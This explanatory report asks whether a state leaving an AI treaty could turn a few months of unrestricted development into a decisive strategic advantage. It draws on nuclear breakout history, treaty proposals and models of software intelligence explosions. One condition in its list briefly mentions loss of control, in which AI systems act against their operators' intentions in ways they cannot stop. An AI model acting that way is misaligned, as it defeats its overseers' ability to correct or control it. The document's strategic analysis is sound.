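# Whether a short AI development lead after treaty exit could be decisive

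## What would it mean to leave an AI treaty and win a decisive lead?

Treaty exit means a state openly leaving an agreement that limits AI development, whether or not it follows the withdrawal procedure. Several groups have proposed that the United States and China agree to limit the most powerful AI systems. How long any such deal lasts depends partly on what a state could gain by leaving. Each party would have a reason to leave first if a few months of unrestricted work could give it an advantage that nobody could reverse. If the advantage would only be temporary, the others could wait, respond and perhaps rebuild the deal. Arms control agreements have ended before. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

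Suppose two powers have capped the training of AI models, and each has inspectors in the other's data centres. The chips there still run, but only to serve existing models to customers. Then one government announces that it is leaving the agreement and sends the inspectors home. Its engineers switch the data centres to training a model far larger than the agreement allowed, and its researchers return to work that the agreement had barred. This national effort to advance AI as fast as possible is a sprint, and a sprint by the other power in response is a counter-sprint. The other power knows about the exit at once, but it still has to decide what to do and then do it. Its response window is the time it has before a response would come too late.

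### Training, compute and automated research

A modern AI model consists of hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, repeatedly measuring how far its output is from the target and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. In a later stage called post-training, the model practises tasks or learns from examples of good answers. Frontier training, which produces the most capable models of the day, takes thousands of specialised chips working together.

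Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of basic arithmetic operations it performs. They often count chips in H100-equivalents, meaning multiples of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

Developers can also get a more capable model from the same compute by using better algorithms. Researchers find such improvements by having ideas, writing code and running experiments, and AI systems already do some of this work. If AI systems came to do all of it, better AI could do better research, which would produce still better AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite independent experts whose median dates for this kind of automation range from 2028 to 2033. Scher and colleagues think this feedback loop could then produce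 substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. A software intelligence explosion is a version of the loop that needs only better software and no additional chips.

They worry that AI development will lead to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody had built it by December 2026.

### What two proposals would limit

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, would limit the size of training runs. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and training with more than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. MIRI's *Summary* adds a separate ceiling of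 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which matters because a developer could otherwise keep improving an old model.

These ceilings would hold new models well below the scale that companies have already reached. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and gives a speculative 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025.

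The treaty would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. States would restrict research into more efficient training methods, better AI chips and ways of spreading one training run over many sites, since any of these could make the compute ceilings ineffective. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice.

An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that, 16 chips need roughly five years to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, while a data centre with 100,000 chips needs about seven hours. A state with such a data centre could therefore exceed the ceiling almost immediately after leaving the treaty. Matching the estimate for Grok 4 would take the same data centre nearly five months, which is most of the time that a short lead is supposed to last.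 A state with more or newer chips would need less time.

The other proposal, "AI 2040: Plan A", lets AI advance. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, describes its plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The plan's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July 2026. In the scenario, an agreement between Washington and Beijing postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

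Kokotajlo set out the plan's four principles in an interview for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Governments would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters. Other companies and countries would be free to catch up with the leaders. If the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the computing capacity built under it, which is why where new chips are located matters so much to the plan.

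In *Introducing Plan A*, the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, describes how the treaty would work. The two governments would locate nearly all existing chips, control the supply of new ones, and move both into data centres that each side can audit. They would then raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The estimate is reassuring about cheating, but it does not apply to a state that leaves openly, which can use every chip it controls unless others destroy or disable them.

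A state that left the agreement in MIRI's draft would resume development from models that had been held back for years. But a state that left Plan A during the pause would start with AI that already matches the best human researchers, and the remaining distance to superintelligence might be short.

### What "decisive" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means technological and other advantages large enough for their holder to achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom used it to ask whether one project could pull so far ahead during a fast takeoff that no competitor would matter. The definition concerns what the holder could do, so a state might have such an advantage and decline to use it.

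For its lead to be decisive, a state that left the treaty would have to be able to prevail over all other states combined, including those with nuclear weapons, and the others would have to be unable to recover. Much of the disagreement about short leads comes from people using "decisive" to mean a smaller advantage.

A temporary military edge can fall short of a decisive lead. For example, a state's AI might let it break into a rival's command networks for six weeks, until the rival rebuilds them. In a crisis, the state could gain a great deal in those weeks and might even win a limited war. But the rival would survive and probably arm itself better afterward.

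An economic lead takes longer to become decisive. *Introducing Plan A* gives an example in which the American and Chinese economies start at the same size, and the American economy grows by 150% a year while the Chinese economy grows by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would be nine times larger, and the United States could easily crush its rival. The gap after six months would be only 12%. Growth at that pace could end in domination, but a rival would have years to notice.

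Another kind of lead is reaching a milestone first, such as building the first model to automate AI research. This counts as decisive only if it lets the leader do something that the follower can neither copy nor survive. By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, but this has not let the United States dictate terms to China.

A state might gain a lead that others could never close, yet still be unable to conquer them, for instance because they kept their nuclear weapons. Such a lead would fall just short of decisive in Bostrom's sense, but it could still be reason enough to leave a treaty, or to fear that another state will.

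### How large the lead is now

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. To measure China's lag in months, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on a given day and calculates how long ago the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. On this measure, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier.

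The data behind that average run only to December 2025, and later estimates are both higher and lower. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in May 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks, two of which developers could not have seen in advance. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 between the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones. This compares the two countries only indirectly, but the comparison is fair because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. Four to eight months is a reasonable range for 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports a forecast that the gap will grow to as much as nine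 months as the United States tightens chip controls and tries to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models.

Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which sounds much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. A difference in test scores can't be converted into a time lag. When both sides score near the top of a test, a few points may correspond to a long delay or hardly any.

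Judging what a power would gain by leaving a treaty requires knowing its rival's catch-up time as well as its own lead. A lead is the time since the leader had the follower's current capability. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current capability if the leader stopped. The two can differ widely. Suppose two powers start level, one leaves, and its AI makes its research ten times faster. After five months its lead is about five months, but it has made about four years of progress at the old speed. A follower working at that speed would need about four years to catch up, while one that could steal the results might need weeks.

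The present gap also depends on what the leader does. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that some Chinese capability comes from Chinese chips, talent and data, and some from the United States, for example through smuggled chips and copied model outputs. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Scher and colleagues guess that a pause by the United States alone would let the nearest Chinese company catch up in around six months. A long treaty could shrink the gap further, as Plan A aims to do. After an exit, the leaving state's advantage might then come less from today's American lead than from restarting development first.

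### Policy in December 2026

No binding treaty limiting frontier AI was in force in December 2026, though many people had called for restraint. In late 2025 tens of thousands signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. In autumn 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for a slower pace but opposed a general pause in two essays titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist. 80,000 Hours reports that Plan A's team gives its proposal, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. No state has therefore ever left such a treaty, and the evidence about what would follow comes from models, scenarios, measurements of current AI and historical comparison.

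### The chain of conditions

For a short lead after treaty exit to become a decisive strategic advantage, all of the following would have to be true:

1. AI research accelerates so much that months of work yield what would otherwise take years.
2. The leaver has the chips, models and staff to begin at once.
3. Its stock of chips is enough to finish the job, even if other states cut off new supplies.
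4. Rivals do not catch up in time, whether through a counter-sprint, copying or theft.
5. The leaver turns better AI into usable military power while it is still ahead.
6. That power overcomes its rivals' second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack.
7. No one stops the sprint by sabotage or force.
8. The leaver avoids loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop.

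Even if each of the eight conditions had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all eight would hold only about 17% of the time. But estimating each condition separately and multiplying the results would be a mistake, because the conditions depend on one another. AI that improved very quickly would be harder for rivals to catch up with, and might also design weapons faster and find ways around a nuclear deterrent. But that speed would also leave less time to check whether the AI was safe, and would give frightened rivals a stronger reason to attack the data centres early.

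## Why might months of AI work matter more than a first few nuclear weapons?

In nuclear arms control, breakout is the move from observing limits to building what they forbid. Analysts usually measure breakout time as the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains an explosive chain reaction) for one bomb. The nearest AI equivalent would be the time needed to train a first forbidden model, which could be as little as seven hours in a large data centre under MIRI's ceiling. But a first nuclear weapon has rarely given its owner a decisive advantage, so anyone who thinks a few months of AI work could do so has to explain why AI is different.

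### Nuclear breakout time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It plans their work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that a state would need seven to ten days to make metal bomb parts if it started with plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, and three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium. Both estimates assume that the state already has the necessary factories and has tested its methods.

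Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, and centrifuges raise that share to about 90% for a weapon. JINSA (2022), an American security policy think tank, says breakout time depends on how much enriched uranium a state holds, how far it has enriched it, how many centrifuges it has and how efficient they are.

The 2015 deal with Iran restricted all four. According to the Washington Institute, Iran previously had 7,154 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67% and 196 kg enriched to nearly 20%. The deal cut the first stock to 300 kg, eliminated the second, and limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of the oldest type. The 300 kg contained at most 11 kg of uranium-235, less than half a significant quantity, so Iran would have had to enrich a lot of natural uranium to make a bomb.

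Ernest Moniz, who helped negotiate the Iran nuclear deal as US energy secretary, says it lengthened Iran's breakout time from a couple of months to at least a year. American negotiators had instructions to reach one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The longer breakout time was meant to give other states time to act. JINSA warns that with less than two months, the United States and its partners might struggle to detect a sprint for a bomb and respond effectively.

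These factors have rough counterparts in AI. Chips are like centrifuges, and a state's existing models are like its enriched uranium. Enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Similarly, a state that left Plan A during its pause might have already done most of the work needed to build superintelligence.

An AI breakout time could also shrink while everyone obeyed the treaty. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed development on the first day, it would catch up with the paused leader after 12 months. If it waited two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because Gan assumes that each side's computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. A treaty that controlled the supply of chips, as Plan A would, could slow this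 decline.

### What the first bombs achieved

Breakout estimates cover only the time needed to produce enough fissile material for a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* stresses that a state would still have to design and build the explosive. The state would also need a way to deliver the weapon, and even then a few bombs might not get it what it wanted.

The United States had the only nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test on 29 August 1949. It used two to help end the war against Japan, which was already close to defeat. Its stockpile then grew slowly, to nine weapons in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. A team of 39 people needed about two days to assemble one, and only about 30 bombers could carry them.

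During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States answered the blockade with an airlift. In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. They expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

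The American nuclear monopoly probably reassured western European governments, and it may have made Stalin more cautious, though historians disagree about how much. It might have become decisive if it had lasted. By 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons, including hydrogen bombs hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. But by then the Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal too.

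On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that one day was enough because it had already served almost all of a notice period in 1993. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, but a notice period gives other states time only if the departing state respects it.

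North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, 45 months after the announcement. The explosion was equivalent to less than 1,000 tonnes of TNT, compared with about 15,000 at Hiroshima. Five days later the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. By 2025 outside researchers estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads. The warheads make attacking the country far more dangerous, a large gain for a poor and isolated government, but they have not enabled it to conquer South Korea or dictate terms to the United States.

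A country can have a very short breakout time and still not build a bomb. After the United States left the 2015 deal, Iran expanded its enrichment programme, and in February 2023 a senior Pentagon official put its breakout time at about 12 days. Iran had still not built a bomb when Israel and the United States attacked its enrichment sites in June 2025.

### When a violation matters

American officials developed a more useful test for their treaties with the Soviet Union. The negotiator Paul Nitze described it at Senate hearings on the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated both sides' land-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range. He considered verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). A violation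 therefore matters most if it is militarily significant and the other side cannot respond in time.

The US government applied similar reasoning to START, the 1991 treaty that limited each side to 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads. Gan describes a 1989 assessment that separated three tasks: collecting information, judging the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker said monitoring should also reveal patterns of small violations that posed no immediate danger.

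Some real violations were unimportant by this standard. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in clear breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but Hafemeister judges that it was not militarily significant for shooting down American missiles. The Washington Times (2010) reported that State Department officials expected Russian cheating on New START to have "little effect if any" on America's ability to retaliate. They pointed out that the United States could respond by loading more warheads onto its missiles and bombers.

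Senator John McCain asked what the point of the treaty was if cheating had no consequences. One answer is that such a treaty is easier to keep, because neither side gains much by breaking it. An AI treaty would lack that stability if a few months of unrestricted work could be decisive.

The large nuclear powers also worried about a kind of breakout that is more like AI treaty exit than building a first bomb is. According to Deep Cuts, an arms control research project, Russian officials objected to an American proposal to limit only deployed warheads. They feared that a state could keep other warheads in reserve, leave the treaty and quickly expand its forces. New START therefore allowed each side 700 deployed launchers but only 800 in total, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains. A state leaving an AI treaty could likewise use chips and models it already had for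 forbidden purposes.

It is hard to say how large a violation must be before it matters. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992), the Joint Chiefs of Staff declined to say how many secretly deployed missiles would be militarily significant. The committee wanted them to set a threshold, preferably before intelligence agencies worked out how Russia might cheat. For open exit from an AI treaty, the equivalent threshold would be measured in months. Other states would have all of those months to respond, but they would need some idea of what the departing state could accomplish in that time.

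### How AI might be different

AI could speed up the research that produces better AI, whereas a nuclear bomb does not help its owner make the next one. In Gan's model, going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months of full-speed work. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

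Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the rate of acceleration, so the model is not evidence that real research would speed up this much. Researchers also need chips to run experiments, and a shortage could slow research even if the AI is very capable. In the model, quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of progress.

AI models are also easier to copy than bombs. Each extra uranium bomb requires its own highly enriched uranium, while an extra copy of a trained model requires only the chips to run it. If a state trained one model that could do the work of an excellent researcher, it might soon have thousands of copies working at once. The first such model could therefore matter much more than the first bomb.

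But the ease of copying AI models also helps thieves. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied its design. The Soviet Union still had to make plutonium, and its first production reactor started up only in 1948. Someone who stole the weights of a frontier model would have the finished product and could use it as soon as they had enough suitable chips.

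Rivals can also learn from published research, or by hiring people who know how the leader's systems work. Gan assumes that this closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month, so the follower gains more from copying when the gap is wider. That rate might be too high for a sprint, since the state leaving the treaty would probably stop publishing and tighten its security.

Additional nuclear warheads also become much less valuable once a state can retaliate after an attack. In 1962 the United States had roughly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but it could not count on destroying every Soviet weapon before one reached an American city. Improvements in AI may keep adding value, since a more capable system might find strategies or technologies that a weaker one would miss. However, AI's military value could level off even while its capabilities kept rising, because factories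 still take time to build and a rival with survivable nuclear forces might remain dangerous to attack.

AI is also a less predictable source of power than a bomb. A bomb may fail, and North Korea's first test was much weaker than planned, but governments know roughly what a working one would do to a city. They know much less about how far a better AI model would help them win a war. A state that left a treaty might spend much of its lead finding out. Its rivals would be uncertain too, and might respond too late or panic over a system that was not very useful.

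### How an advantage grows

The value of a head start depends on how the leader's advantage changes over time. Suppose two states begin building bombs four months apart and each makes two a month. Once both are building, the leader stays eight bombs ahead, but that lead matters less as the arsenals grow. Two years after the leader starts, it has 48 bombs and its rival has 40.

Now suppose they are developing AI instead, and its usefulness can be measured on a single scale. If each state's AI doubles in usefulness every four months, a state with a four-month lead always has AI twice as useful as its rival's. But if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a quarter less time than the one before, the leader's AI is four times as useful as its rival's after about 11 months and eight times as useful after about 13, although the rival is still only four months behind. Theft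 could erase much of that advantage, and even an eightfold advantage might not be decisive.

Reaching a particular level first may also matter less than it seems. In Gan's model, a follower that secretly resumes work at the start of a three-year pause overtakes the waiting leader after a year. But if the leader restarts on schedule, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and does so within four months of restarting. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be with equally capable AI on the same date. For the breakout to be decisive, the follower would have to use its temporary lead to do something the leader could not reverse.

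## How far could AI research accelerate within months?

The faster AI improves, the more a lead of a few months is worth. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of this period with the usual gap between competitors. In past races for important technologies, the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union.

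If takeoff lasted days or weeks, the leader would almost certainly finish it before anyone else had started. If it lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time and none would get far ahead. If it lasted months or a few years, either outcome would be possible. Chinese models were four to eight months behind American ones in 2026, so the United States would finish before China began only if takeoff lasted about half a year or less.

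### Could a slower takeoff still give a decisive lead?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected a future like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people concluded that no single project could then take over the world, because others would always be close behind. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's forecast but gave at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to gain such an advantage.

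Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A lead worth those 30 years would shrink to three years if technology advanced 10 times faster, and to less than four months if it advanced 100 times faster.

A project could get that far ahead by keeping its discoveries secret. Everyone can use published research, but the leader can also build on its own secrets, so it can extend its lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions.

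One reader replied that the German army of 1939 would have collapsed in 1910, because it relied on trade and supplies that did not yet exist. Others might also form a coalition and share their research. Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult, since AI progress depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. Parties to an AI treaty might find it easier, because they would already be working together to enforce its limits.

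Kokotajlo later described a more serious problem in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). The original argument had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Suppose a strong wind provides most of the push for both cars, as published research does for competing projects. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds becomes much smaller. A project that relied mostly on public research would therefore struggle to keep a lead of several years as progress sped up.

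This correction matters less for treaty exit. The departing state would start while its rivals were still obeying the limits, and it would probably stop publishing. A rival that started three months later with equally good chips and AI would stay about three months behind, but the difference in capability would grow as research accelerated. In a conflict, that difference probably matters more than the number of months. Christiano's doubts were also mainly about companies, and Kokotajlo quotes him as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less time if progress accelerated.

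### A model of AI improving AI

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip design or chip production. Designing chips and building factories takes a long time, so software is the most likely source of a large acceleration within months.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the software loop with an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling requires three papers, the two researchers need only a month and a half, and progress accelerates. If it requires six papers, they need three months, and progress slows.

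The same idea can be written as an equation. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed set of chips can do:

growth rate of A = c × A^k

Here c is a constant that sets the initial pace, and k is the gain from having more AI researchers minus the loss from ideas getting harder to find. If the two effects cancel out, k is zero and A doubles at regular intervals. Otherwise each doubling takes 2^(−k) times as long as the one before.

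With k = 0.2, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the last. All the doublings together then take 1 / (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times as long as the first. If the first took a month, the equation would predict infinite efficiency in less than eight months. That cannot happen, because there is a limit to what any set of chips can do. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, point out that this kind of growth usually levels off into an S-shaped curve, and say nobody knows when that would happen for AI research.

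Eth and Davidson use a related measure, r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. In the simplest version of the model, k = 1 − 1/r, so progress accelerates if r is above 1. The table shows how much software would improve in six months.

| r | k | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Gain in six months if the first doubling takes one month | Gain in six months if the first doubling takes three months |
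|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.00 | 7-fold | 3-fold |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 64-fold | 4-fold |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.87 | 1,800-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | no limit after 3.4 months | 5.8-fold |

Eth and Davidson guess that AI software was doubling about every three months in early 2025, counting both efficiency and new abilities. They assume a one-month doubling time just after AI fully automates AI research, though largely for illustration. Starting from a three-month doubling time, even strong feedback produces less than a sixfold gain in six months. A short sprint would therefore produce extraordinary gains only if AI had already made research much faster when the sprint began, or did so soon afterward.

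### How strong is the feedback?

Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing past software progress with growth in the number of researchers. They took their main figures from Epoch AI, whose central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to between 1 and 4 because most of these figures leave out improvements made after the main training run, as well as abilities that earlier models lacked altogether. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply of chips, since the past progress happened while researchers were getting more chips.

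These adjustments are educated guesses, and they are large enough to determine whether progress accelerates or slows. In a footnote, Eth and Davidson give a 30–60% probability that full automation of AI research would cause a software intelligence explosion, assuming the chip supply stays fixed and people do not deliberately prevent the explosion. They were reluctant to give a number because they did not want readers to rely on it too heavily.

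Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gave about a 60% chance that full automation would lead to more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would lead to more than ten. At those average rates, six months would bring at least 18 months of progress in the first case and five years in the second. Davidson has since agreed with critics that the paper understated the uncertainty about how far software can improve, and that a wider range would make very dramatic intelligence explosions more likely.

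### Would experiments and training runs slow it down?

If every new idea requires a large experiment, thousands of extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, additional researchers can compensate for scarce compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, scarce compute eventually holds research back, no matter how many researchers there are.

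Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, wages, computing prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this, Whitfill and Wu calculated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make an explosion plausible.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of frontier models, which had made an experiment close to the size of the latest model more expensive even though each chip operation had become cheaper. Their estimate of the elasticity was now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. A software intelligence explosion would then require software progress to keep accelerating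 even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu think is unlikely.

The data cannot show which estimate is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, which is a serious problem because the calculation is about how companies choose that number.

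Researchers could get by with fewer large experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. These methods would help less if important improvements worked only in very large models.

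Some past software progress may have depended on having more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for the main phase of training by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 a year at small scale.

Training also takes time. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first training run after full automation takes two months and each later run takes 75% as long as the one before. Any number of runs would then fit into eight months, but only four would finish in the first six, or three if each run took 90% as long as the last. Davidson estimates that the need to train new models would make the path to strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long. A state in a hurry could rely more on improvements that do not need a full training run, such as better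 post-training or software tools for its existing models.

Progress could also speed up and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" in which AI improves only some parts of the software. For example, if a program runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, perfect code can only double its speed. Researchers would then depend on progress in other areas, where AI might be less helpful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI that does more work with the same chips from AI that can take over tasks only people could do before. Running more copies of a model helps less if the research still depends on people for an essential task.

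Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might accelerate in "narrow" abilities, such as improving algorithms, without getting much better at other practical work. After six months, a state could then have AI systems that are exceptionally good at coding and mathematics but only modestly better at other tasks. That limitation would matter a great deal if the state needed new weapons to make its lead decisive.

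### A three-month head start

Gan's model shows how a short lead could become a large one. Capability rises from 0 to 1 over the model's 18-month path from automated machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its rate of increase is

research productivity × square root of research compute.

Productivity rises tenfold as capability goes from 0 to 1. By the end, growing compute has sped up research by a further factor of 2.8, so capability is rising about 28 times as fast as at the start. This is why the second half of the range takes only about three months.

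If two states are equal except that one is three months behind in both capability and compute, the follower is only about halfway when the leader reaches 1. But stocks of chips might keep growing while the follower waits to respond. If it starts three months late with as much compute as the leader has by then, it would be at 0.71 when the leader reaches 1, according to Gan's equations.

The result also depends on the assumed rise in productivity. If AI made research only three times as productive, and the process still took 18 months, the follower that was three months behind in everything would be at 0.64. With no rise, it would be at 0.75, because growing compute alone gives the leader an advantage. If productivity rose tenfold but neither side's compute grew, the process would take about 32 months, and the follower would be at 0.73.

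None of these results is a forecast. The halfway point may also be misleading, because a follower at 0.5 would already have AI well beyond what is needed to automate machine learning engineering. The follower would finish within three months if nothing stopped it, or sooner if it could copy the leader. A three-month head start would be decisive only if the leader could use its finished system to stop the follower from finishing.

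### What AI could do in research by late 2026

AI was already doing much of the routine work of AI research. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, which tests whether AI can fix problems in real software. Most people Clark met at frontier companies wrote code entirely through AI. Reliable AI coding speeds up experiments, but researchers still have to decide which ones are worth running.

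*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, describes a small pilot in which people used one of two Claude models to speed up a script for training AI. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, making them 1.8 times as fast. The task had a clear goal and an easily measured result, so the pilot provides little evidence about how much AI helps people choose a research question.

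According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that Claude could handle the incremental work between major breakthroughs, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about research direction. Anthropic added that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help. The same article describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model after receiving fairly vague instructions. These examples show AI managing long stretches of research with little supervision, but they do not show it inventing a fundamentally new approach. The few decisions left to people may also be among the most important.

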